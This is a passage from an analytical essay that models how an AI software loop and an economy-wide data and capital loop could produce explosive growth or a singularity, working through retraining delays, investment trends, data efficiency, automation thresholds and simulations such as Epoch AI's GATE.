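For this slow economy, though, physical limits matter more than delays. After output has risen a thousandfold, the stocks are growing at only 9.5% a year, or 19% per turn of the loop, and the smooth formula still works well. By the time growth reaches 50% a year, the stocks are about 1.3 million times their starting size.

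Delays slow an economy more if it starts out growing fast. If the stocks initially grow by 60% per two-year turn, a thousandfold rise in output takes about 17 years, instead of the 11 that the smooth formula gives for 30% annual growth.

A software explosion can be too fast for the smooth formula from the start. If efficiency initially doubles every month, its instantaneous growth rate is about 830% a year, or over 200% per turn if each turn of the loop takes three months. The formula would be a fair guide only if turns took well under six weeks.

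At the top of Tadepalli's range for the returns to research, the smooth formula predicts a singularity after about four months. Only one complete three-month turn fits in that time, so that date means very little unless most improvements work without retraining. But even with three-month turns, the same values imply that software improves at least several hundredfold in the first year.

### Whether turns can keep getting shorter

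In a rough Forethought research note, Davidson argues that retraining would slow a software explosion without blocking it. Davidson estimates that software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good model in half the time. If it uses one extra doubling to halve the training time, the pace of the whole loop doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer.

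The slowdown is bigger if AI takes over the research suddenly, while training runs are still long. In one of Davidson's simulations, software becomes infinitely good after five months if there is no retraining, after 16 months if the first training run lasts 100 days, and after ten months if it lasts 30 days. He thinks an explosion would be unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs had already become shorter or companies found large improvements that don't need retraining.

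This is consistent with Ord's theorem because Davidson's training runs can shrink without limit, so infinitely many turns fit into a finite time. The disagreement is about whether real training runs could do the same. In their paper for Forethought, Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. But that record can't show that a useful training run could ever take a minute. Davidson's argument also depends on companies spreading training over more chips at once, and he says retraining could slow the explosion much more if they can't.

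Ord expects that the time per turn will reach some minimum in every kind of loop. This seems more plausible than it shrinking to zero, since even a perfect algorithm needs time to move data between chips and to check that a new model works. The minimum could still be far shorter than today's three months.

Suppose the first turn of the loop takes 13 weeks and each later turn takes 10% less time than the one before. With no minimum turn time, infinitely many turns fit into 130 weeks. A one-week minimum changes nothing for about the first 120 weeks, after which every turn takes one week. If each turn improves AI by 10%, the initial growth rate is about 46% a year, and once turns take one week, AI improves about 140-fold a year.

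Ord considers a similar course plausible, in which progress is exponential while people do the research and then speeds up as AI shortens each turn of the loop. Progress becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, once turns can't get any shorter, and finally levels off as AI runs out of room for improvement. Ord notes that monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would fit a path that never becomes infinite, even if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points every month. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, because the trend in capability can't show whether growth is heading for a singularity.

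Some measures of AI could become infinite without anything strange happening. For example, the average time between failures becomes infinite when a system reaches 100% reliability. Ord doubts that such a measure could drive a real explosion, since making fewer mistakes doesn't by itself make the next turn of the loop much shorter.

Ord told Wiblin that he thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely but credible. He also warns that AI research could become dangerously fast without one, for example if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew.

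## Why the economy-wide loop is likely to be slower

The economy-wide loop is likely to be slower because it starts more slowly. A country's stock of machines and buildings usually grows by a few percent a year, while AI software has been getting about three times as efficient every year. The strength of the feedback matters less and could favour either loop. The gap would shrink if an automated economy could build machines much faster than today's economy does, or if machines could learn jobs from much less data. (Calculations in this section without a named source are illustrations.)

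### Starting growth and feedback strength

In both loops, the time to the singularity is T = 1/(φ × g0), where φ is the excess exponent and g0 is the initial growth rate. Suppose φ is 0.2 in both. If machines do nearly all the work and the stocks of data and capital grow at 5% a year, the singularity is 100 years away. If software efficiency triples every year, its continuously compounded growth rate is about 110% a year, and the singularity is about four and a half years away.

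The table varies both inputs. One of its growth rates comes from *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an engineer's forum post. The post reports that South Korea's capital stock grew by about 13.2% a year at the peak of the country's boom. This is equivalent to 12.4% a year with continuous compounding.

| Initial growth rate | Years to singularity, φ = 0.05 | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.4 |
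|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 100 | 50 |
| 12.4% (South Korea's capital stock at its peak) | 161 | 40 | 20 |
| 41% (growing 1.5-fold a year) | 49 | 12 | 6.2 |
| 69% (doubling every year) | 29 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 110% (tripling every year) | 18 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 230% (growing tenfold a year) | 8.7 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

The starting growth rate explains most of the gap. Raising it from 5% a year to a yearly tripling makes the wait 22 times shorter, whereas raising φ from 0.05 to 0.4 makes it eight times shorter. The plausible values of φ for the two loops also overlap. Many measured returns to data lie between 0.1 and 0.35. For software, φ equals λ − β. With λ at 0.6, Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns to research puts φ at 0.04, and the top of the range puts it at 0.36.

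The yearly tripling is uncertain too. It describes pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues also list yearly estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole development process, and one of 1.5-fold for small training runs. Even the lowest figure gives a singularity after about 12 years at φ = 0.2. But companies made these gains while hiring researchers and buying chips. With a fixed stock of chips, progress could slow, or it could speed up because there would be so many AI researchers. An eightfold speed-up, the median in Davidson and Houlden's simulations, would shorten the four and a half years to seven months. A fall to a tenth of the present pace would lengthen them to 45 years.

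A bigger doubt about the software loop is whether it leads to a singularity at all. If λ = 0.6 and software initially triples every year, the singularity never comes when r, the ratio λ/β, is below one, and it comes within 100 years when r is above about 1.015. Software would reach a singularity later than the economy in the first example only if r were between those values.

The condition for a singularity is easier to meet in the economy-wide loop. Because machines can build more machines, any positive η is enough if machines can do all the work and inputs in fixed supply, such as land, account for a smaller share of output than η. In the software loop the stock of chips is fixed, so each improvement has to create more research capacity than the next one uses. An economy-wide singularity could therefore be more likely than a software-only one and still take much longer.

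The formula counts years from the moment when machines do nearly all the work in the loop. For software, that work is AI research. For the economy-wide loop, it is all paid work, so that moment probably comes later as well. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate only the software loop, partly because "larger economic feedback loops will be slower", but they don't calculate how much slower.

The two singularities also occur in different quantities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI systems find better algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The software loop depends only on the narrow ones. If each gain in efficiency improves broad capabilities less than the last, perhaps because AI systems lack data on ordinary jobs, software could improve explosively while economic growth hardly speeds up.

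### Whether the AI boom could provide a fast start

AI chips are capital too, and their stock is growing much faster than 5% a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of around 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, 2026), the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. The chips are also getting better at running AI agents, the work that matters most. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) finds that the capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold.

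Suppose these chips formed their own data loop, in which AI systems earned money, generated records and paid for more chips. With capacity growing 2.6-fold a year and η = 0.2, the formula gives a singularity in about five years, nearly as soon as in the software example.

But the formula holds only if the loop pays for its own growth. Suppose an AI industry has a capital stock of 100. It reinvests 10 a year from its own revenue and gets another 60 a year from outside, so its capital grows at 70%. If η is 0.2, the formula then implies a singularity in seven years. But suppose the outside money stays at 60 a year and data initially grows at 10%. After seven or eight years, the capital stock is ten times as large, so the outside money adds only 6% a year to it. Learning has raised the contribution from the industry's own revenue to 14%, so total growth is 20%. The singularity comes after just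 under 40 years, compared with 50 without outside money, so the boom speeds it up by far less than the initial growth rate suggests.

To keep growth at 70%, the outside money would have to grow about as fast, which it can't do for long. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. It expects AI investment worldwide to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Goldman Sachs' *Artificial Intelligence* gives about the same total. If the world economy grows at 5% a year in money terms and AI investment keeps growing at 70%, AI investment will reach 10% of world output in less than five years and 100% in less than ten.

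The companies are already stretching their finances. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026, up from $359 billion in 2025 and $31 billion a decade earlier. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at those four companies and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Much of that cash comes from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping.

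Forecasters expect the largest cloud companies' spending to stop rising as a share of GDP soon. In *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, Slok (2026) reports a consensus that it will be roughly 3% of GDP every year from 2027 to 2029, up from 1.4% in 2025. A 3% share is more than twice the peak of the telecoms boom in 2000 and less than half the peak of the American housing boom in 2005. If the forecast is right, spending will grow only as fast as the economy. Chips get about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the computing power that companies buy would still grow by a little over a third annually. Epoch AI stresses that total compute could keep growing, since companies can add to the stock for years without raising their spending. But to keep compute at the top AI companies growing fourfold a year, total investment would eventually have to more than double annually, which Epoch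 AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy.

The AI industry could also come to fund its own growth from revenue. Cunningham and colleagues point out that their equations for the economy also apply to a single company, which can buy more chips as its revenue rises without raising chip prices much. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, far faster than the world's stock of AI chips. But Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies still finance most of their spending with investors' money. A loop funded by revenue also needs customers, whose incomes depend on the rest of the economy until AI does much of the economy's work.

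AI might reach that point before investment runs out. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, assumes that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, which is close to the speed of one H100. By that measure, the chips in existence at the end of 2025 matched about 20 million brains. If computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will match the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers in between five and six years. By then, AI investment would take about 13% of world output if it stayed on its present path. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the trends in computing, investment and data can continue until 2030, which covers most of that period. But having enough chips for every job is of little use if the software can't do the jobs. So the boom could help machines take over most work sooner, but today's growth in compute is a poor guide to how quickly the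 loop would run after that.

### The case for broad automation

Erdil argues that AI progress will speed up dramatically only after machines have taken over much of the economy. He argues that AIs doing research while confined to a data centre would run short of computing power and real-world data, and that only a much faster-growing economy could supply enough of both. In April 2025, his median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years. He gave a 10% chance that, within the next decade, software progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. He called his arguments against a software-only singularity "not very strong", and thought such a singularity would be about as likely as not if those arguments failed.

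Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes a related case from the history of growth. American labour productivity has risen by about 1.9% a year since 1988. Private and public research and development explains about 0.4 percentage points of this, and more capital per worker explains about half. The rest comes from sources such as better management and learning by doing. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour. Replacing workers everywhere should therefore add more to output than replacing researchers, and the larger economy could reinvest its output and learn from a larger volume of work. The essay calls this a "general automation explosion".

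These figures are good evidence that most of the money is in ordinary work, but weaker evidence about speed. They show what research contributed while researchers were scarce, and a software loop would multiply the number of researchers thousands of times. The historical contribution of learning by doing does not favor a fast economy-wide loop either, since it is only part of a total that has grown by less than 2% a year.

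The essay also predicts that machines will take over many ordinary jobs before they take over research. An American occupational survey lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and by the essay's assessment only six can be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others involve hands-on work, such as handling tissue samples or toxic materials. AI research needs much less hands-on work because nearly all of it happens on computers. So far, the order looks different from the prediction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over three years, while staff at AI companies report large gains.

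In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), Erdil and Besiroglu predict that the economy will double every year after full automation. With η = 0.2, stocks that double annually reach the singularity in about seven years, not much later than software that triples annually. On this view, most of the delay comes before the loop begins.

It is unclear whether machines and factories could multiply that quickly. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* argues that people overestimate the physical obstacles. Much of the price of an advanced machine, such as a hospital scanner, pays for the skilled labour of designing and making it and its parts. If AI did that labour almost for free, the same investment would buy far more machines. The post adds that a solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, so energy alone would not rule out growth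 of nearly 100% a year.

The argument shows that today's 5% is not a natural limit, but not that 70% or 100% is achievable, because a solar panel that has generated as much energy as it took to make has not also produced the mine, the factory and the power lines. China's electricity production, another of the post's examples, grew by about 14% a year between 2004 and 2007. Even that rate, exceptionally fast by historical standards, would put the singularity nearly 40 years away at η = 0.2. Construction times would also constrain an economy that doubled every year, since a two-year project would span two doublings.

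### Whether data must arrive at the speed of work

Even with unlimited money for machines, the economy-wide loop would still need data to learn from. In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, records of a task accumulate only as fast as people or machines do it. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, defends a similar view of real AI systems. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target.) Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but expects the resulting systems to be good mainly at tasks they can practise inside a data centre.

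The argument starts from a difference between programming and most other work. The internet contains an enormous amount of code, and the code is the work itself. For most other jobs, it contains descriptions and advice but no record of the steps people took. Reed's example is the board game Dominion, which a language model can write convincing advice about without being able to play well. AI companies often respond by building practice environments. At one supplier, an engineer spends about a week on each environment to fix a single weakness. Reed argues that the companies would not need to fix weaknesses one by one if training generalised well.

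Reed argues that learning to get more out of existing data wouldn't help AI systems when the relevant data doesn't exist. Simulations can't replace the missing data either, because AI systems would have no way to check a simulation of a task they don't yet understand. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of programming skill, and a simulated negotiation is probably even harder to grade. Some information also doesn't exist until someone acts. For example, a company can't know exactly how customers will react to a product before it goes on sale, and the customers may not know either.

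Reed admits that the essay makes its claims boldly and often flippantly, and much of its support is analogy. Still, AI companies behave as if they need records of real work. Farboodi and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI expects AI systems to train on recordings of professionals doing their daily jobs, and that a start-up is building virtual offices, with an email inbox and a Slack account, where AI systems can practise.

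Davidson's September 2026 essay for Forethought responds to this kind of argument. He agrees that today's AI systems would need a huge amount of data to learn every job. But he expects a software explosion to produce better learning algorithms first, and thinks these would work well outside the data centre even if the systems trained inside it did not. A neural network that has learned chess can't play Go, but the algorithm behind Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned both games. The transformer, a network design developed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning long before anyone did physics or accounting, yet people can learn both.

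Algorithms that learn as efficiently as people do would need little data for each job. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have about 300 years of experience after four months. An occupation with three million workers accumulates that much in less than an hour. The economy already does far more work than such an algorithm would need to observe, so the main task is recording it. Allowing for firms that refuse to share their data, Davidson guesses that AI could learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion.

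He describes several ways AI researchers could get such algorithms. They could improve training itself, though he isn't sure this alone would match human efficiency. They could also improve how models learn from what they see while working, generate artificial examples from a few real ones, or look for an entirely new approach. To find out whether an algorithm generalises, they could develop it on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones, such as a complicated computer game or specialised accounting software. This partly answers Reed, who doubts that researchers could judge a learning algorithm without a varied set of real problems, because digital tasks are varied and some of them are real. But an algorithm that learns to use accounting software won't necessarily be able to learn to run a hospital ward.

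Davidson's reply depends on the software explosion happening first, because the plan to learn each job from 1,000 recordings relies on an algorithm the explosion would produce. He would be surprised if data shortages made the explosion take more than twice as long. He is less confident about the stage before the explosion, because automating AI research may require records of how researchers work. He also considers it very plausible that a shortage of compute could block the explosion.

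The 300 years of experience also consist of 1,000 separate four-month stretches. Together they would cover many rare situations, but none would show how a long project turns out. This matters little for a call centre but a lot for a drug developer. Davidson accepts that AI would take longer to learn skills specific to one position, because it would have to shadow the person in that position, as an apprentice does.

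The two essays disagree less than they seem to, because Davidson asks how soon AI could do existing jobs, while Reed asks how soon it could become far better than people at everything. Recordings of skilled workers are a good way for machines to reach human level. To get far beyond it, machines need to find out whether their own new methods work, and outside mathematics and programming that often means trying them on real patients, customers or materials. The economy-wide loop can start once machines do nearly all the work as well as people, so Davidson's argument is a reason to expect an earlier start. But the loop reaches a singularity only if machines then keep improving without limit, and Reed's argument that this requires feedback from the real world seems hard to refute.

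### What better learning algorithms change

The equations of the data model show how much a gain in data efficiency is worth. Suppose that a new algorithm lets machines learn as much from one record as they used to learn from e records. Machine productivity is then

m = f × (e × D)^η = e^η × f × D^η

The gain multiplies productivity by e^η, as a higher f would, so data and capital both grow e^η times as fast from then on. The exponent on D is still η, so the excess exponent stays the same. The time to the singularity therefore falls by a factor of e^η. The table starts from the 100-year example, with η = 0.2.

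| Gain in data efficiency | Initial growth of the stocks | Years to singularity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 100 |
| 10-fold | 7.9% | 63 |
| 1,000-fold | 20% | 25 |
| 100,000-fold | 50% | 10 |
| 5 million-fold | 110% | 4.6 |

Language models train on tens of trillions of tokens, while a person may hear and read a few hundred million words before adulthood. If models learned as efficiently as people, they would need very roughly 100,000 times less data, which would be enough to cut the wait from 100 years to ten. The economy-wide loop would need a gain of about five million-fold to be as fast as software that triples every year.

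Data efficiency helps more when returns to data are strong. At η = 0.5, the loop that starts at 5% takes 40 years, and a thousandfold gain in data efficiency shortens it to about 15 months, ignoring the time needed to build anything. A new algorithm could also change η, which the calculation holds fixed. The three training methods that Kim and colleagues compared had nearly the same exponent, but they were all variations on one approach.

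A gain in data efficiency has a much larger effect on when machines can start doing a job than on how productive they are once they can do it. In the "cold start" variant of the model, the new algorithm divides by e the amount of data that machines need before they are useful, whatever the value of η. If machines would otherwise need 300,000 years of recorded experience to become useful at a job, a thousandfold gain reduces this to 300 years, which Davidson's 1,000 workers could record in four months. At η = 0.2, the same gain makes machines that are already useful only four times as productive.

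## Models in which software, compute and data loops run together

The software loop and the economy-wide loop can run at the same time and strengthen each other. Better software makes AI workers more productive, their output pays for more chips and generates more data, and chips and data help produce better software. Loops that would each fade alone can therefore reach a singularity together. In one simulation that combines them, the singularity comes within six years of AI taking over all software research, but the simulation leaves out bottlenecks. (Calculations in this section without a named source are illustrations.)

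### Research that speeds up other research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several kinds of research, including AI software and computer hardware. Progress in one field can make research in the others more productive. For example, better chips run more AI researchers, who improve software, and better software lets each chip run more of them.

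Without automation, the economy has only one loop, in which investing output in capital raises output further. Diminishing returns to capital keep this loop from making growth explode. When AI can do part of the work, output can also be invested in additional AI workers, some of which do research. Growth then explodes if the technological loops between fields and the economic loop through output are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

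### What the dominant eigenvalue measures

A single stock grows to infinity in finite time if its yearly gain is proportional to the stock raised to a power above one. Several stocks that affect each other require a table of these exponents. Suppose an economy has two stocks that can grow, the efficiency of its AI software and its amount of compute, and their product is the number of AI workers. The table then gives the percentage by which each stock's yearly gain rises when either stock increases by 1%.

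| | 1% more software efficiency | 1% more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in software efficiency | +0.8% | +0.4% |
| Yearly gain in compute | +0.6% | +0.6% |

Software would have an exponent of 0.8 if compute stayed fixed, and compute would have an exponent of 0.6 if software stayed fixed, so growth in either one alone would fade. But if both stocks rise by 1%, both yearly gains rise by 1.2%. The gains grow faster than the stocks, so growth speeds up. The table's dominant eigenvalue is 1.2, and growth explodes whenever this eigenvalue is above one.

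In most tables, the two stocks don't rise in step. But there is always some mix of increases, such as 1% more software and 3% more compute, that raises each stock's yearly gain by the same multiple of that stock's percentage increase. This multiple is the dominant eigenvalue.

Cunningham and colleagues give a shortcut for cases where growth in either of two stocks would fade alone. Each stock's shortfall is one minus its own exponent. Growth explodes if the product of the two shortfalls is smaller than the product of the two cross effects. Here the shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.08, and the cross effects multiply to 0.24, so growth explodes. If 1% more compute raised the yearly gain in software by only 0.1%, the cross effects would multiply to 0.06, and growth would fade.

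The data economy of Farboodi and colleagues fits the same scheme. When machines do nearly all the work, 1% more data raises output by η% and 1% more machines raise it by 1%. Output adds to both stocks, so 1% more of both raises the yearly addition to each by (1+η)%. The dominant eigenvalue is therefore 1+η, the same exponent that produced the singularity in the reduced data model.

The eigenvalue shows whether growth explodes, but the date of the singularity also depends on how fast each stock is growing at the start. The next table uses the two-stock example, where the eigenvalue is always 1.2.

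| Initial growth of software | Initial growth of compute | Years to singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 100 |
| 5% | 96% (2.6-fold a year) | 28 |
| 110% (tripling every year) | 5% | 14 |
| 110% | 96% | 4.8 |

When software starts fast and compute starts slowly, software growth first slows from 110% a year to about 71% over four and a half years. In that time, the additional AI workers raise compute growth from 5% to about 36% a year, and after that both growth rates rise. So even a software loop that would have faded on its own can shorten the time the economy takes to reach a singularity from a century to 14 years.

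### How much automation an explosion needs

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about their paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate how much of people's work AI would have to take over for growth to explode. They need only the share of income that goes to labour, the returns to research in each field, and the share of tasks that AI automates in each sector. If AI automates the same share in every sector, growth explodes once that share reaches 13%.

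A reduced version of the model, which is not theirs, gives nearly the same figure. Let s be the share of workers' tasks that AI takes over in every sector, and suppose that output and all research combine human and AI work with an elasticity of substitution of one. Growth explodes if

s × (1 + r_S + r_H + r_A/(1−α)) > 1

Here r_S, r_H and r_A are the returns to research in software, hardware and the rest of the economy, and α is the elasticity of output with respect to ordinary capital. The 1 in the brackets comes from using output to buy more chips. Epoch AI uses 1.25 for r_S, 5.2 for r_H and 0.35 for α in its simulations, and an estimate for the American economy puts r_A at about 0.32. With these values, the terms in the brackets add up to 7.9, so the threshold is 12.6%.

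The threshold is low mainly because hardware research has been so productive. Davidson and colleagues find that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, or about five times as much in the reduced version of the model. The hardware estimate covers decades in which chips improved very quickly, and it would be too high for the future if chips are getting close to physical limits.

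Growth becomes more sensitive to automation as the automated share of tasks approaches the threshold. Automating 8% of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate, and another five percentage points make growth explosive. Measuring the automated share to within a few points would be very difficult, so an economy could be close to the threshold without anyone being sure of it.

### The six-year simulation

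Davidson and colleagues also simulate a case in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors. When calibrated to trends in AI progress, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. The column mentions two such trends: the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, and the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022.

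In the reduced version, 5% automation outside software research adds about 0.33 to a total that has to exceed one. Fully automated software research adds its own return, r_S. In a software-only loop, r_S would have to be above one, but with 5% automation elsewhere, 0.67 is enough. This lower threshold matters because a substantial part of Tadepalli's range for r_S, 0.45 to 2.52, lies between 0.67 and one.

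A lower threshold makes a singularity more likely, but not necessarily soon. Even if software initially tripled every year, an excess exponent of 0.01 would put the singularity about 90 years away. Davidson and colleagues also say that close to the threshold, output in their model may take "many decades" to become infinite. They call the six-year result an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calibration.

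The date would also be later if growth slowed once outside investment levelled off, as in the earlier example of an AI industry with fixed outside funding.

### How bottlenecks change the result

The 13% threshold and the six-year date both depend on the assumption that AI work can always make up for a shortage of human work. If tasks are complements, each additional AI worker adds less to output than the one before. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" and consider it an important feature of the economics of AI. The entries in the table of exponents then shrink as the economy grows, and the dominant eigenvalue can fall below one.

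In the two-stock example, a 1% increase in AI workers raises output by 0.6%, and growth explodes only while this figure is above one third. Suppose that AI does 60% of tasks, that σ is 0.5, and that each automated task starts with as many AI workers as each other task has people. If the number of AI workers triples but AI still does 60% of tasks, the figure falls to one third and the explosion ends. If AI's share of tasks also rises to 72%, the figure stays at 0.6 and growth keeps accelerating.

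The pace of automation matters as much as its level. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can be explosive despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's feedback measure works in a similar way. Neither model explains what determines the pace of automation. In the data economy, prices and accumulated records determine it, which gives automation a reason to continue but also ties its pace to the speed of ordinary work.

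### Three feedback loops in one condition

Cunningham and colleagues start from the software loop and add the economy to it. They allow more capable AI to produce better AI in three ways:

| Feedback loop | How it works |
|---|---|
| Core software loop | More capable AI finds better algorithms, which make AI more capable |
| Training compute and data | More capable AI raises output, which pays for training compute and generates data, and these make AI more capable |
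| Research compute | More capable AI raises output, which pays for chips that run experiments and AI researchers, and these find better algorithms |

The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, adjusted for how much existing algorithms help or hinder the discovery of new ones. AI progress accelerates without outside help if the strengths of the software, compute and data loops add up to more than one, assuming that spending on compute and the flow of new data rise in proportion to output. If better AI did not raise output, only the software loop would remain.

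The loop through training compute and data has a strength of

(rise in output from 1% more capability) × (rise in capability from 1% more training compute + rise in capability from 1% more data)

If this loop's strength is above one, AI progress accelerates even without better algorithms, because a bigger economy buys more compute and generates more data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Farboodi and colleagues for the claim about data.

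Cunningham and colleagues' condition nevertheless has no term for extra chips that run more AI workers in ordinary jobs. It only allows extra chips to improve AI systems and speed up research. The data economy's singularity depends on those additional workers, because data contributes only η to the exponent and the rest comes from additional machines doing additional work. The omission hardly matters while AI does little of the economy's work, but once AI does most of it, the missing term approaches one and the condition would badly understate the economic loops.

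Cunningham and colleagues calibrate only the software loop, both for simplicity and because they expect the economic loops to be slower. Calibrating all three would require five more elasticities, and hardly any data exist for some of them. For example, they found only minimal estimates of how much AI companies spend on data.

The figures they collect allow a very rough comparison. Each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index seems to make research 9% more productive, against a threshold of 15%, so the core software loop has a strength of about 0.6. Executives in one survey expect AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8% over three years. If the index keeps rising by 14 points a year, that is about 0.02% per point, which gives the loop through training compute a strength of roughly 0.001 for the whole economy. The economy-wide loops therefore add almost nothing at present.

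The result is very different for a single AI company. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, or grown about 8% per point. If better models caused all of this growth, the loop through training compute would have a strength of about 0.5. If chips made up two thirds of research spending, the loop through research compute would add 0.3. With the core software loop, the total would be about 1.4, well above the threshold.

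That total is probably too high. Some of the revenue growth comes from customers discovering what existing models can do, and staff at AI companies may have overestimated how much AI helps them. If better models caused half of the revenue growth and AI doubled researchers' productivity instead of quadrupling it, the total would be 0.7. The calculation also assumes that companies' spending follows their revenue, but investors supply most of the money. Still, the company-level loop seems far more important today than the economy-wide one, and it could make growth accelerate even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone.

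Under this condition, a loop that takes three years counts as much towards the total as one that takes three weeks. If the software loop had a strength of 1.1, progress could accelerate as fast as companies can do research and train models. If it had a strength of 0.6 and the economic loops supplied the other 0.5, sustained acceleration would have to wait for sales, chip orders and construction. The economic loops are also more exposed to politics. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

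### Narrow and broad capabilities

Software progress may also accelerate without economic growth doing the same, because the core software loop needs only the narrow capabilities that help find better algorithms, not the broad ones that raise economic output. Cunningham and colleagues think that an acceleration in narrow capabilities could spread to mathematics, programming and other tasks whose answers are easy to check, while progress elsewhere stayed slow.

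Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how the benefit of better software changes as software improves. Suppose that 1% more efficient software initially makes AI 1% better at ordinary work, and that this benefit shrinks by 0.3% with every 1% gain in efficiency. Broad capabilities then accelerate only if software's excess exponent is above 0.3. With an excess exponent of 0.2, software would approach a singularity while AI's progress at ordinary work slowed. Even infinitely efficient software would make AI only 28 times better at ordinary work.

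If the benefit shrinks because AI lacks data about ordinary work, those data would have to come from ordinary production, and the data loop would set the pace of broad progress. Software research may need data too. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of training text. They think filtering gives a one-time boost, but AI could help create the practice environments and other material used in later training.

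Narrow progress could also lead to broad progress. An AI system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning on the job. Davidson's argument about learning every job from a few recordings depends on this kind of discovery. Cunningham and colleagues think such a discovery is possible, but expect narrow capabilities to accelerate first.

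Within the software loop, AI might speed up work on some algorithms but not others, which would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If two steps of a process each use half of the compute and AI makes one infinitely efficient, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's potential can at most double its speed. An apparent explosion could therefore end early, even if the loop's measured strength was above one at the start.

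### GATE, a simulation of the whole economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation in which investment pays for chips and research, more effective compute lets AI automate more tasks, and the resulting output pays for more investment. Depending on the assumptions, AI raises economic growth to between two and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. Most of the gains arrive over about a decade, and AI becomes able to do most tasks within two decades even under conservative assumptions about research.

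Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the default version of their simulation can pass 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI that can do 50 to 70% of tasks. They then added three pessimistic assumptions: investors are unsure how much AI can automate, companies capture only part of the value of their research, and workers who lose their tasks never move to others. Growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and it became explosive around full automation.

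The default version is too fast to be credible. It has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call far too aggressive. One cause is that it assumes $25 trillion of investment in AI in 2025, almost a quarter of world output, when actual AI investment was expected to approach only $1 trillion in 2026. A planner who knows that full automation is coming would spend enormous sums to bring it forward, but real investors have doubts, competitors and limited funds.

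GATE also leaves out both loops compared here. Data is not an input, so ordinary work does not improve the AI. Software improves only through research spending, which comes out of the economy's output. In the default version, doubling that spending speeds up software progress by 10%. Potlogea and Ho conclude that a software explosion as usually described is impossible in GATE, because improving software by several orders of magnitude in a year would require the whole economy to grow by more than 1,000%.

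A finite-time singularity can't happen in GATE either. According to Epoch AI's current documentation, software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025 by default, computing per dollar can improve about 100,000-fold, and waste heat limits total computing. The AI workforce and output therefore stay finite. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on the assumptions, not as forecasts, and warns that they are probably poor near and after full automation, when the data loop would become important.
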